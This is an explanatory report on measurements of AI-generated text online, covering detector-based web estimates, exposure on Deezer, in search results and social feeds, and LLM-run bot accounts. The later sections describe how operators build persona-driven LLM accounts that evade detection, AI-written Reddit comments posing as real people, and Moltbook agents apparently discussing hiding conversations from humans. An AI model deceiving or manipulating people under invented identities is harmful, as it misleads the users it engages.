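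Dolezal and colleagues collected pages that the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine first saved between August 2022 and May 2025, with at most one page per site. They kept only English pages with a paragraph of at least 100 words and ran Pangram's commercial AI detector on the longest paragraph. By mid-2025, about 35 percent of newly saved pages were AI-generated or AI-assisted, up from almost none before ChatGPT.

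Pew Research Center cites this match with its own 35 percent as support, but Pew's figure covers everything published over more than three and a half years, including early 2023, when AI text was still rare. The other figure covers only the newest sites as of about a year earlier. If AI's share of new pages has been rising, the two methods should give different numbers, so the match is partly a coincidence.

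The highest estimate comes from Graphite, a marketing firm that helps companies appear in search results. Its *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*, published in October 2025, found that AI articles had overtaken human ones in November 2024. It used a single detector that wrongly labeled 4.2 percent of pre-ChatGPT articles as AI-written. In May 2026, Graphite replaced it with *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, which covered 55,400 articles and averaged the results of three detectors, from Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks. The change lowered the estimates by an average of 3.3 percentage points. In the new estimates, AI's share of new English articles reached 36 percent a year after ChatGPT's release and 49.6 percent in early 2025, then stayed near half, at 49.9 percent in early 2026.

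If Graphite's own tests are a good guide, detector errors hardly affect its total of 49.9 percent. The three detectors wrongly flagged under 2 percent of older human articles and missed about 1 percent of AI ones, so correcting for these errors changes the total by less than half a point. But Graphite measured the miss rate on articles that models had written from a short summary, with no human editing. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) notes that people now use AI to outline, draft and rewrite, which makes the division into "AI" and "human" articles less clear than Graphite's chart suggests.

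Graphite's selection of pages matters more. It counts only dated articles with article markup, hidden labels that search engines use to identify what a page contains. Businesses that publish to attract search traffic have good reason to add these labels and produce articles cheaply, so the sample probably contains more AI text than new pages in general. The figure from Dolezal and colleagues is lower partly because they included only one page per site. A site with 5,000 AI articles counts once in their sample, the same as a club's home page, but could contribute many articles to Graphite's.

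Newspapers have much less AI text. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) checked 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. Pangram's detector classed 9.1 percent as either AI-generated (5.2 percent) or mixed (3.9 percent). The share was 1.7 percent at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3 percent at smaller ones. Weather reports had the highest AI scores of any topic, which is unsurprising because publishers were automating them from data long before ChatGPT.

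These newspapers had more AI text in other languages (31.0 percent) than in English (8.0 percent), unlike the web as a whole. Most of the non-English articles were in Spanish, and small bilingual newsrooms may rely heavily on AI to translate or rewrite. Translation alone probably didn't cause the flags, because AI scores tended to fall when Russell and colleagues machine-translated 300 English articles. The difference from the web-wide figures may therefore reflect a particular group of American publishers, though weaker detection of non-English text on the web could also contribute.

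| Source | What it covers | Date | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages with at least 500 characters | August 2026 | 23.6% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages of that length | August 2026 | 32.8% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English sites, one page each | Mid-2025 | about 35% |
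| Graphite | New English articles | Early 2026 | 49.9% |
| Russell and colleagues | US newspaper articles | Summer 2025 | 9.1% |

These studies all use a Pangram detector, so they are not fully independent. Pangram gave two of the research teams free or subsidised access, and some of its employees worked on the newspaper study. Results from other companies' detectors offer some support. GPTZero's results matched Pangram's for 88 percent of the articles in a test set of 1,000 news articles, and each of Graphite's three detectors showed a similar trend.

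### Why the total rises when the share of new pages does not

Some of these estimates measure AI's share of all pages now online, and others measure its share of newly published pages. The share of all pages is usually lower because many of those pages predate ChatGPT.

AI's share of all web pages can also keep rising after its share of new pages has levelled off. Suppose a web starts with 1,000 human-written pages and gains 200 a year, half of them written by AI. If nobody deletes anything, AI will have written a quarter of all pages after five years and a third after ten.

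| Year | New AI pages | All AI pages | All pages | AI's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 1,200 | 8.3% |
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 1,400 | 14.3% |
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 1,600 | 18.8% |
| 4 | 100 | 400 | 1,800 | 22.2% |

Graphite's plateau and the growth that Visokay and colleagues found can therefore both be real. In this example, though, the total rises more slowly each year as it approaches 50 percent, whereas the estimate from Visokay and colleagues grew faster after January 2025 than before. Growth also sped up in the uncorrected figures from Bestvater and colleagues. For .com pages, they rose from 5.5 percent in the first half of 2025 to 6.6 percent in the second half and 9.4 percent in early 2026.

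A constant AI share of new pages doesn't explain that acceleration. The share may still be rising among pages that Graphite doesn't count, such as product descriptions and company pages. Site owners may also be publishing more pages than before, or using AI to rewrite old ones, which adds AI text without adding pages. The detectors may also be producing more false alarms than before.

### Why two studies of the same archive differ threefold

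Bestvater and colleagues found AI text in 10 percent of English pages in July 2026, while Visokay and colleagues estimated the figure at 32.8 percent for English-only pages a month later. This is the largest disagreement, and the difference between stock and flow can't explain it because both figures describe the stock. Both also come from Common Crawl and rely on Open Pangram.

The correction for detector errors, which only Visokay and colleagues made, can't explain a gap this large. Open Pangram flagged about 1 percent of the Pew team's pages from before ChatGPT. With that false positive rate, the correction would raise 10 percent to 33 percent only if the detector caught about 28 percent of AI text. In independent English tests, it caught at least 66 percent. At 72 percent, the corrected figure would be about 13 percent. The Bayesian model also implies that Open Pangram catches more than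 90 percent of AI text on English web pages. In that case, the correction adds very little, and flags must already have been far more common before the correction than in the Pew sample.

Timing and weighting don't explain much of the difference between the two figures either. At the recent rate of growth, one month adds about one percentage point. Both figures also give every page equal weight, because Visokay and colleagues adjusted their sample to match the number of pages in each group.

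The choice of pages explains much more. The 500-character minimum excluded 42 percent of the pages in the archive, while Pew Research Center's methodology mentions no minimum length. If the same proportion of English pages fell below the limit and none of them contained AI text, the share would drop from 32.8 percent to about 19 percent of all English pages. The Pew sample may also include pages that mix English with another language, where AI text is less common. Including all of those would lower the figure to about 16 percent.

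Visokay and colleagues made a similar comparison. They calculate that their detector would flag roughly 13 to 19 percent of all English pages if they skipped the step that extracts the main text. They write that this range "brackets" Pew's 10 percent, but 10 is below the range. Their calculation removes more than half of the gap but leaves 3 to 9 percentage points.

The text each team gave the detector probably accounts for some of the rest. Visokay and colleagues used a program that isolates a page's main text. The Pew team used Common Crawl's ready-made text files, which tend to also include menus, notices and footers. Pangram trained its free model on passages of up to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), so the article may have had less influence on the score when a page had long menus.

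The cut-offs differ too. The Pew team chose 0.2 because it brought the results close to those of Pangram's commercial detector. Visokay and colleagues set theirs so that Open Pangram would flag 1 percent of human texts in a standard test set, but it flagged 4.5 percent of old web pages in English. Even if none of the short pages they excluded would have been flagged, the rate for all old English-language pages would be about 2.6 percent, more than twice the Pew team's. Their procedure was therefore more likely to label a page as AI-written, and it may also have flagged more lightly edited text.

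It is unknown how much each of these differences contributes, and part of the gap is unexplained. Running both procedures on the same few thousand pages would resolve most of the uncertainty. Existing results from the commercial detector don't show which estimate is right. It agreed with Open Pangram on 96 percent of the pages that the Pew team checked, but the team had prepared those pages using its own procedure, and Visokay and colleagues used the commercial detector only on old pages. For now, a reasonable estimate is that AI wrote or edited 10 to 19 percent of all English pages, and perhaps a third of English pages with a substantial amount of text.

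### Forecasts that nearly everything would be AI

These estimates are all far below some well-known forecasts. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) cites a 2022 report in which Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated that AI would generate 90 percent of online content by 2026. Graphite's figure for new articles, the highest here, is a little over half that.

In 2022, Timothy Shoup of the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies forecast that AI would generate 99 to 99.9 percent of the internet's content by 2025 to 2030. People often omit his condition, quoted in Tech Newsday's *AI content to dominate online landscape by 2030* (2023), that GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, "gets loose". Shoup said the internet would then be "completely unrecognizable".

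It is debatable whether that condition came true. GPT-3 never spread freely, but much better models did, and anyone can now download and run some of them. If that counts, the early end of Shoup's range was wrong by a wide margin, at least for text. The late end is still four years away, but it looks very unlikely for web pages. If the share that Visokay and colleagues found kept growing by 8.1 points a year, it would reach about 59 percent at the end of 2030. Reaching 99 percent by then would take growth of about 17 points a year, and nearly all the human-written pages now online would have to disappear or be vastly outnumbered by new ones.

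## What is published compared with what people see and hear

Exposure is what people see, hear or use, and AI's share of it can be very different from its share of what is published. On the French music service Deezer, AI-generated tracks make up more than half of new uploads on the busiest days but only 1 to 3 percent of plays. On LinkedIn, by contrast, 42 percent of the posts that people scrolled past in the largest available sample were AI-generated.

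AI's share of what is published differs from its share of what people see and hear because almost nobody browses a whole catalogue. People see what a search engine ranks near the top or what a recommendation system (a program that picks songs, posts or videos for each user) shows them. Suppose a site has ten posts, two of them written by AI. If each human post gets 100 views and each AI post gets one, AI accounts for 20 percent of the posts and about 0.25 percent of the views. If the recommendation system then shows one of the AI posts 10,000 times, AI's share of views rises to about 93 percent, even though nobody has published anything new.

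Something like the second case happened on Facebook in the third quarter of 2023, when one of the site's twenty most viewed posts contained an AI-generated image and was viewed 40 million times. Michigan Public (2024) reported that Facebook's algorithm often appeared to be boosting AI posts. A few AI images can therefore reach an enormous audience even while AI's share of all posts is small.

### AI music on Deezer

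Deezer offers the clearest comparison because it runs its own AI detector on the music it receives and knows what its customers play. It receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, a company announcement from October (Wendel, 2026). These tracks get few plays, and most of those plays may not come from listeners. Deezer found that up to 85 percent of the tracks' streams in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning that someone had inflated the count, typically with bots, to collect royalties.

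If the 85 percent figure still held in October 2026, genuine listening to AI tracks would make up 0.15 to 0.45 percent of all streams. The true share is probably somewhat higher, since "up to" suggests that 85 percent was the highest figure Deezer found.

The fraud works because of how streaming services divide their money. According to AI Productivity's *Deezer*, most use a pro-rata system, in which each song's rights holders receive a share of the money equal to the song's share of all streams. Suppose a service has $1 million to pay out for a month with 100 million genuine streams, so each stream earns one cent. If a fraudster uses bots to add a million streams, the pool doesn't grow, so the fraudster collects about $9,900 of it and every other artist's payment shrinks by about 1 percent.

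Fraudsters don't need AI to fake plays of songs, but AI makes the fraud harder to spot. A million plays of one unknown song would look suspicious. Spreading them across a thousand songs would attract less attention, and a music generator can produce that many very cheaply. This explains why someone would upload huge numbers of tracks that no person is likely to hear.

Deezer removes streams from its royalty calculations when it detects manipulation, whether a person or a machine made the song. It identifies AI tracks by signatures that distinguish synthetic audio, including the output of generators such as Suno and Udio. Since June 2025, it has labelled albums on which it detects AI tracks, and it keeps those tracks out of its automatic recommendations and its editors' playlists. Users can still find them by searching, but Deezer plans to add a switch by the end of 2026 that hides them from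 search results too.

The number of tracks detected differs somewhat from the number uploaded. Deezer (2026) reported flagging more than 13.4 million AI tracks in 2025, and Wendel's total for January 2025 to August 2026 is over 42 million. That leaves roughly 28.6 million for the first eight months of 2026, or about 118,000 a day, well above the 90,000 a day that Deezer says it receives. The detector may have caught older tracks already in the catalogue. Any AI tracks it still misses count as human music in all of these figures.

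Deezer deliberately makes AI music hard to come across, so the low share of plays also doesn't show that listeners would reject it. Spotify, a much larger service, was not labelling AI music in August 2025. That month, Michigan Public's *AI-generated music is here to stay* (2025) described an AI-generated band, presented as four shaggy-haired men, with two albums of generic psychedelic rock. Its songs had turned up in Discover Weekly, a playlist Spotify assembles for each user.

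*Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57 percent of more than 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. The polling company Ipsos surveyed streaming users in eight countries for Deezer, and 74 percent thought they had no such tracks. The two groups are different people, so the figures don't prove that any particular person was mistaken, but the large gap suggests that many were.

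AI music can reach 57 percent of people while making up only 1 to 3 percent of plays, because the 57 percent includes everyone with at least one AI track. Someone with one AI track among thousands counts the same as someone who listens to nothing else. If everyone had 500 tracks in their playlists and AI tracks were scattered among them at random, 57 percent of people would have at least one even if AI tracks made up only 0.17 percent of the total, or about one in 600.

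### AI articles in search results

The marketing firm Graphite, which found that AI writes about half of new English articles, has also measured how many AI articles appear in Google's results. For *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?*, the firm collected the first two pages of results for 31,493 search terms in ten subject areas in June 2025. It kept the English articles and lists, split them into 500-word pieces, and ran a detector made by the company Surfer on each piece. It counted an article as AI-generated if the detector attributed more than half of it to AI.

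By that count, 14 percent of the articles were AI-generated. The share was 7 percent among articles ranked first and above average among those ranked below tenth. Since people mostly click on results near the top, AI's share of the articles they open is probably below 14 percent.

Detector errors make these figures too high. Graphite puts the detector's false positive rate at 4.2 percent and its miss rate at 0.6 percent. With the correction formula used for web pages, 14 percent becomes (14 − 4.2) / (99.4 − 4.2), or about 10 percent, and the 7 percent for first place becomes about 3 percent. The correction assumes that the detector makes mistakes as often on high-ranking articles as on Graphite's test articles, which may not be true.

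Much of the gap between AI's 14 percent share of articles in Google's results and its half share of new articles could come from the articles' age rather than from Google filtering out AI writing. Google's results include articles from before ChatGPT, while the other figure covers only new ones. If 40 percent of the articles in the results dated from after ChatGPT's release, and AI wrote half of those, AI's share of the results would be 20 percent without any filtering. Graphite's data don't show how much of the gap is due to age.

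The order of the results is better evidence that AI articles do worse in search. For each search term that returned both kinds of article, the researchers picked one of each at random and compared their positions. The human articles ranked higher, and the difference was far too consistent to be due to chance. This comparison controls for the subject but not for the age of the article or the reputation of the site. Search engines favour pages that many others link to, and AI text is less common on well-linked sites. Google could therefore rank AI articles lower without trying to identify them.

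How often people come across AI articles also depends on the subjects they read about. The detector confidently classed 4.5 percent of food articles and 4.7 percent of news articles as AI, compared with 13.3 percent of articles on cryptocurrency and 14.1 percent of those giving productivity advice.

Graphite had found 12 percent in May 2024, but it used a different detector then, so the small rise to 14 percent may not be real. Graphite's *AI Content & Search* gives the same 12 percent for pages that are more than half AI-generated, and only about 3 percent for pages that are entirely AI-generated. Many of the "AI articles" in search results may therefore be partly human work. Graphite didn't examine articles that people had drafted with AI and then heavily edited, which may do better in search.

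Counts of AI-generated articles leave out the AI text people read in the summaries above Google's results and in chatbot answers. When Graphite put questions to ChatGPT and Perplexity, 18 percent of the articles they cited were AI-generated, only slightly more than in Google's results, but AI wrote all of the answers. The growth of summaries and chatbots could therefore increase people's exposure to AI text considerably, even if search engines excluded every AI-generated article.

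### AI posts in social feeds

The detection companies GPTZero and Pangram have measured what people encounter on social media. Both offer browser extensions that check posts as the user scrolls and label those that appear to be AI-generated. The results cover posts that reached someone's screen, so they reflect what people see more closely than a sample of everything published would.

GPTZero checked 43 million posts between February and October 2026. *Scrolling through ghosts* (Cui, 2026) reports that from July to October, the detector classed 18 percent of posts on five platforms as AI-generated. Pangram's smaller collection contains about a million posts from users who agreed to share their data. *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn* (Spero, 2026) reports that 13.8 percent of these were fully AI-generated. The Decoder breaks down Pangram's results by post length.

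| Platform | GPTZero, July–October 2026 | Pangram, 50–250 words, April–June 2026 | Pangram, over 250 words, April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 42% | 30% | 41% |
| Facebook | 25% | – | – |
| X | 13% | 9% | 29% |
| Reddit | about 5% | 3% | 13% |
| YouTube | about 5% | – | – |
| Medium | – | 28% | 31% |
| Substack | – | 12% | 10% |

The two companies use different detectors and have different users, but their results are fairly similar where they overlap. Both found a far higher share of AI posts on LinkedIn than on X or Reddit. The overall average of 18 percent is much less informative, because it depends on how many posts come from each platform. The share is far lower for someone who reads only Reddit and far higher for someone who reads only LinkedIn.

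Length explains some of the differences between platforms. AI makes it easy to write at length, and GPTZero flagged 38 percent of posts of 1,000 to 2,000 characters as AI-generated. Short replies made up 72 percent of the Reddit items in Pangram's collection, and people wrote 98 percent of those replies. AI generated 11.6 percent of the posts that started a discussion. Even when Pangram compared items of similar length, these posts were about five times as likely as replies to be AI-generated. Reddit's low average therefore partly hides how often AI writes the posts that set the topic.

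LinkedIn's share is high even though people post there under their real names and in front of employers. Spero concludes that people are more willing to let AI write for them in professional settings than in casual or anonymous ones. LinkedIn has also encouraged this with a built-in writing tool, first called "Write with AI" and now "Enhance post". Most of these posts may therefore come from real people who didn't write their own text, so the figures are little help in estimating how many accounts are bots.

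#### How well these figures measure exposure

Both collections count each post once, however many users saw it. AI's share of views is therefore lower than the figures in the table if human posts get more views on average, and higher if AI posts do.

The people who install these extensions aren't typical either. Spero told 404 Media that Pangram's figures are probably a "lower bound", because people who care enough to install a detector are more likely to block or mute accounts that post AI text. That is plausible, but the figures could also be too high. People may install a detector because their feeds are full of AI writing, and heavy LinkedIn users have the most reason to install one.

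People can also see a post in their feed without reading it. Bloomberg's *AI Writes Almost Half of LinkedIn Posts Despite Slop Crackdown* (2026) quotes James Noll, a software engineer in Manchester who compares using a detector to wearing "magic glasses" and doesn't open the posts it flags. For someone like Noll, AI's share of the posts he reads could be close to zero. Most people don't have posts flagged for them and have to judge for themselves.

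The biggest omission is video, because the extensions check only text. The figure of about 5 percent for YouTube therefore doesn't cover the videos themselves, and a feed of only AI-generated clips could score zero if people wrote the text around them. TikTok and Pinterest, where most of the content is video or images, are missing from both sets of results. These figures therefore can't show whether the exposure claim is true for social media as a whole.

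#### Whether the share is still rising

Bloomberg reports that AI's share of posts on LinkedIn rose from about 30 percent in March 2026 to 42 percent in July, based on more than 10 million posts that GPTZero's users saw. The trend across platforms is less clear. Hutchinson (2026), in *More than 40% of LinkedIn posts flagged as AI-generated*, describes a rise from 10 percent early in the year to 19 percent in July, but the first figure covers three platforms and the second covers five. Facebook, which GPTZero added in between, has a higher share than X or Reddit, so its addition may have contributed to the increase. Since July, the share has stayed at 18 to 19 percent across the same five platforms.

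LinkedIn gave users a button for reporting AI slop, and by August they had pressed it more than a million times. According to the company, content identified as slop had become 40 percent less visible (Kitson, 2026, *LinkedIn says it has reduced AI slop by 40%*). GPTZero's figure of 42 percent for July to October doesn't necessarily contradict this. Slop is a narrower category than AI-generated text, since a careful post written by a model may not be slop. And if LinkedIn showed a bad post to 600 people instead of 1,000, GPTZero would still count it once, as long as one of those 600 used GPTZero.

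Comparing what people see with what people publish might show how much LinkedIn's ranking filters out. The detection company Originality.ai analysed 5,000 public LinkedIn posts from July 2026, each at least 100 words long, and classed 81.2 percent as likely AI, according to AdNews' *More than four in five LinkedIn posts now likely AI-generated* (2026). That is about twice the share that Pangram's users saw among long posts. For filtering alone to explain the gap, LinkedIn would have to hide about five-sixths of the AI posts and none of the human ones. Of every 100 posts published, 13 by AI and 19 by people would remain, making 41 percent of the visible posts AI. Other causes probably contribute, since the two companies use different detectors and samples. Originality.ai picked posts on nine topics, while Pangram's sample depends on whom its users follow. Running one detector on both sets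 of posts would show how much of the gap is due to filtering.

*90% of social media posts are now AI-generated* (Miller, 2026) gives an even higher figure. It attributes the 90 percent to the Media and Journalism Research Center, which reportedly analysed 40,000 public posts on LinkedIn and Facebook. The article presents this as evidence that the dead internet theory is "becoming reality" but doesn't explain how the centre chose the posts or which detector it used. GPTZero found 42 percent on LinkedIn and 25 percent on Facebook, and no mix of posts from the two platforms would reach 90 percent at those rates. The centre may have selected an unusual group of posts or counted posts with any trace of AI editing. Either way, the figure isn't a sound basis for claims about social media in general.

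### Whether human makers lose out anyway

One view is that AI material does human makers little harm because search engines and recommendation systems keep most of it out of sight, much as spam filters do with junk email. Another is that human makers lose income and visibility even when this filtering works.

Deezer's figures mostly support the first view for music. Genuine plays of AI tracks take well under 1 percent of the royalty pool if the 2025 fraud rate still holds, and Deezer doesn't pay for the fraudulent plays it catches. Wendel cites a much gloomier forecast, that nearly 25 percent of creators' revenues could be at risk by 2028. It comes from a study by the consultancy PMP Strategy and CISAC, an international body for organisations that collect authors' royalties. If the whole loss came through pro-rata streaming payments, AI tracks would need about a quarter of all paid streams,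 at least eight times their present share on Deezer. But the estimate isn't limited to Deezer, and other services may recommend AI music freely. Creators can also lose work when, for example, a shop or a video producer uses generated background music instead of licensing a song.

The economists Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel reported in 2026 that new book releases on Amazon had tripled since the arrival of LLMs. Average quality had fallen, but quality among the better titles had not. The extra books hardly matter to a reader who chooses from bestseller lists and reviews. They matter more to a new author with no reviews, whose book now has to stand out among three times as many.

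Stock images, the ready-made pictures that websites and advertisers buy, offer the strongest support for the second view. Samuel Goldberg and H. Tai Lam's 2026 study of an online marketplace found that AI-generated images crowded out human-made ones. This happens because a customer who wants, say, a picture of a woman with a laptop needs only one. If the marketplace adds a hundred good AI images of that scene, a photographer's picture may drop from the first page of results to the fourth. Each AI image may sell only rarely, but together they can take most of the photographer's sales.

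Quality filters can't prevent this, because the AI images that compete with the photographer's are the ones good enough to pass. Such filters work best against material that nobody wants, which also does the least damage to human sales. Deezer instead withholds AI-generated tracks from recommendations, however good they are. A similar rule in an image marketplace would protect the photographer better, but customers who don't mind how a picture was made would have fewer to choose from.

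## Automated accounts and the claim that someone coordinates them

Nobody has a reliable count of the social media accounts that language models run. Platforms report how many bots they remove, but not how many remain, and measurements of AI text in people's feeds don't show whether a person or a program posted it. The claim that someone coordinates these accounts is easier to test. Governments and companies run secret networks of them, but the known networks are separate, often work for rival governments, and mostly reach few people. People trying to make money seem to run much of the rest.

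### How an LLM-run account works

Older, scripted bots post text that their operators wrote in advance, so platforms can catch them by searching for sentences that recur across accounts.

The operator of an LLM-run account starts instead with a persona, such as a retired nurse in Ohio who gardens and worries about electricity bills. A program searches the site for suitable posts and sends the model a prompt for each one, containing the persona, the account's recent messages, the post to answer, and an instruction such as to reply casually in under 30 words. The recent messages help the model keep the persona consistent. The program publishes the reply after a random delay, then checks for responses to continue the conversation. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026) describes a similar method, in which researchers gave models a real user's persona and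 past messages to imitate that user's style.

Many operators automate only part of the work. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group, probably employed by a private Chinese technology company, that asked ChatGPT to write short comments from invented Americans and code to automate logins on several platforms. People still planned the campaign and wrote reports about it, with ChatGPT's help.

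Searching for repeated sentences doesn't catch these accounts because the model words every reply differently. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and Wang, 2026) combines an account's text with its behaviour, since a hundred accounts that post around the clock may stand out even if each one writes well. Careful operators try to vary the behaviour too. One of the Chinese group's reports recommended creating believable daily-life personas, keeping backup accounts, and separating the accounts' activity so that Facebook wouldn't notice the coordination.

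Researchers also lack confirmed examples of AI-run accounts. One earlier dataset identified such accounts on Twitter by messages that revealed they were AI-run, such as a chatbot's refusal to answer. A detector trained on this dataset may miss accounts that don't post such messages.

### How many there are

Sam Altman wrote in September 2025 that "it seems like there are really a lot of LLM-run Twitter accounts now". A month later, Alexis Ohanian said that "so much of the internet is now just dead" (Rogelberg, 2025, *Reddit cofounder Alexis Ohanian says ‘so much of the internet is dead’*). Neither man gave a count to support his opinion. Both had a business interest in the subject, since Altman's company sells language models and Ohanian was preparing to relaunch a social site.

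A common academic estimate is that 9 to 15 percent of active Twitter accounts behave like bots. Wang and colleagues still cite it in 2026, but it comes from a 2017 study in which researchers trained a classifier on accounts' posting times, contacts and wording. The study predates both ChatGPT and Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter, now X, so its estimate can't show how many accounts LLMs run today.

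X's own figures are for accounts it has suspended. In April 2026, its head of product, Nikita Bier, said the company was suspending as many as 208 bots a minute, according to Roboin's *X may continue its ban wave* (2026), or about 300,000 a day at that rate. *Twitter suspended 800 million accounts last year* (Cluley, 2026) reports that X told British MPs it had suspended 800 million accounts in 2024 for manipulation and spam, or nearly 2.2 million a day. Either suspensions had fallen by about 86 percent or, more likely, the two figures cover different things.

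Even a consistent count of removals wouldn't show how many bots users encounter. A spammer might run 100 accounts, lose them to X's removals every night, and register 100 more each morning. X would then suspend 36,500 accounts in a year, although there were never more than 100 at once. If X stopped looking for bots, it would report no suspensions even though the bots were still there.

Meta says about 4 percent of its more than three billion monthly users are fake, according to Fowler (2026) in *You've Been Arguing With an Internet Bot*. That would be at least 120 million accounts. This estimate is more useful than a count of the accounts Meta has removed, because it covers those still present. But Meta bases such estimates on its own review of limited samples, and a person may run a fake account.

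Outsiders can't easily check any of this because they don't have the internet addresses and device records that platforms use to identify bots, and in 2023 X ended the free data access that many academic studies had relied on. Platforms also have a financial interest in reporting many removals and a low estimate of the bots that remain, because advertisers want to reach people. Advertising brought in $847 million of Reddit's $895 million revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026).

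Reddit says it removes an average of 100,000 accounts a day, often before users see them, according to Business Standard's *Reddit may ask you to verify if you are human*. PPC Land's *Reddit at 21* adds that the company prevents 23 million views of spam and cancels 2 million inauthentic votes a day. Reddit's discussions are mostly public, so researchers can at least compare these claims with the text on the site. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) covered 42 million posts and comments from 2022 to 2024 and found little machine-written text overall, though its share reached 9 percent in some communities in some months.

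A later study, *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026), examined 223,775 comments from 149 communities. Machine-written comments had not grown faster in communities where people go for information than in the others. One detector found a relative fall of 5.7 percent, but a second detector didn't confirm it. The comparison would miss an increase that affected both kinds of community equally, but the result fits Pangram's finding that people wrote 98 percent of the short Reddit replies its users saw. Pangram partly credits Reddit's spam policy, which it says effectively removes accounts that generate replies in bulk, according to PPC Land's *LinkedIn carries 62% of flagged AI content, Pangram data shows*.

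The evidence from Reddit therefore suggests that AI runs a small share of the accounts that reply, but it is indirect. In these studies, a person who pastes in ChatGPT's answer looks like a machine, and a bot that reposts an old human comment looks like a person.

### Where bots and people mix

In 2024, Facebook pages published large numbers of AI-generated images designed to attract reactions. The best known, nicknamed "Shrimp Jesus", showed Christ merged with shrimp. Others showed children beside artworks they had supposedly made. Many of these posts drew hundreds or thousands of comments containing only the word "Amen". Bots, believers, or both could have written them.

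404 Media's *Facebook’s AI Spam Isn’t the ‘Dead Internet’* argued that "zombie internet" was the better name. Its reporter had spent months scrolling through the spam, using a personal account from 2005 and two accounts created for the reporting. The article describes a mixture of bots, people, and "accounts that were once humans but aren't anymore", with very little social connection among them. That last group complicates any count of bots, because a hacked or abandoned account can have ten years of real photographs and friends, so its history looks human even after a program takes over.

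Meta has also added automated participants to Facebook itself. Its chatbot, Meta AI, can answer a question in a Facebook group if nobody has replied within an hour. In an interview published in December 2024, Connor Hayes, a Meta vice-president, said the company expected AI characters to exist on its platforms "kind of in the same way that accounts do", with biographies and profile pictures. Users then found several AI profiles that Meta had created in 2023, and Meta deleted them in January 2025 after complaints. This shows that a large company wanted more artificial accounts. People sometimes cite it as proof of a plan to replace users, but Meta announced the idea publicly and had labelled the profiles as AI.

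In a secret experiment from late 2024 to early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments in r/changemyview, a Reddit community where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The accounts' invented identities included a rape survivor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some replies, the researchers first used another model to infer the other user's age, sex and politics from that user's past posts. They told the moderators only afterwards. Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

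In their draft, the researchers reported that the AI comments were three to six times as likely as human ones to change someone's mind, and that users never raised the suspicion that AI had written them. The persuasion figure is weak evidence because outside experts never got to review a final paper. The lack of suspicion is more relevant here, because it means a small team could run such accounts for months among people who were there to argue closely with strangers. But the researchers checked the comments before posting them, so the experiment doesn't show that fully automatic accounts would have done as well.

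Digg had a much worse problem with bots. Ohanian and Kevin Rose, one of its original founders, reopened the link-sharing site to the public on January 14, 2026. It closed on March 14, citing an "unprecedented bot problem" among other difficulties. Its chief executive, Justin Mezzell, wrote that spammers immediately noticed that links from Digg still counted for a lot in Google's rankings. A small new site where users vote on links is easy to manipulate because a few dozen fake votes can decide what reaches the front page. Digg returned in May as an AI news aggregator that collects material from X and doesn't need its own community.

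Moltbook launched in January 2026 as a network that people could read but where only AI agents were supposed to post. It soon claimed 1.5 million agents, some of which appeared to discuss founding religions or hiding their conversations from humans. The security company Wiz then found an exposed database that listed only about 17,000 human owners, an average of roughly 88 agents each. The site also couldn't verify that an "agent" wasn't a person using a script, so people may have written some of the strangest posts.

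### Testing the claim of coordination

IlluminatiPirate's accusation depends on four premises: governments and companies secretly run fake accounts, they use AI to do so, those accounts make up much of what people encounter, and a single group, led by the US government, directs them.

Governments do run secret accounts. X told British MPs that Russia was the most active state manipulator of the site, followed by Iran and China. Reuters reported in 2024 that the US military had also used at least 300 fake accounts to discredit China's Covid vaccine in the Philippines. That campaign is the closest known match to the theory's accusation, but it targeted one rival and ran in only a few countries.

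The use of AI in covert influence operations is also well documented. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes four cases. Some operators appear to work for hire. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Russian operation that also produced advertisements for unlicensed gambling, which suggests a company selling propaganda alongside ordinary marketing.

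The evidence on reach supports the theory much less. OpenAI rates operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for activity that stays on one platform and doesn't spread, to Category Six, for operations that lead to violence or a change in policy.

| Operation | Main use of AI | Measured reach |
|---|---|---|
| "Tech and Tariffs" (China, June 2026) | Short comments and cartoons | Category One |
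| International Burke Institute (Russia, August 2026) | Posts and comments in several languages | Low Category Three |
| "Dark Clark" (Russia, October 2026) | Internal reports | Category Five |

Most posts from the Chinese campaign got little or no visible engagement. The Burke Institute was a fake think tank with an elaborate website, but OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) says it reached "relatively small audiences". Typical posts got few views, and its related Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 subscribers, according to Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Exposes Russian Influence Campaign Behind Fake Think Tank*.

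"Dark Clark" is the best evidence that such operations can matter. It was the first Category Five operation that OpenAI had disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). It ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Although it had the greatest reach of these operations, it depended heavily on real people. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to a superior, and much of the centre's published work seems to have come from local employees who didn't know they were working for Russians, as Antoniuk explains in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026).

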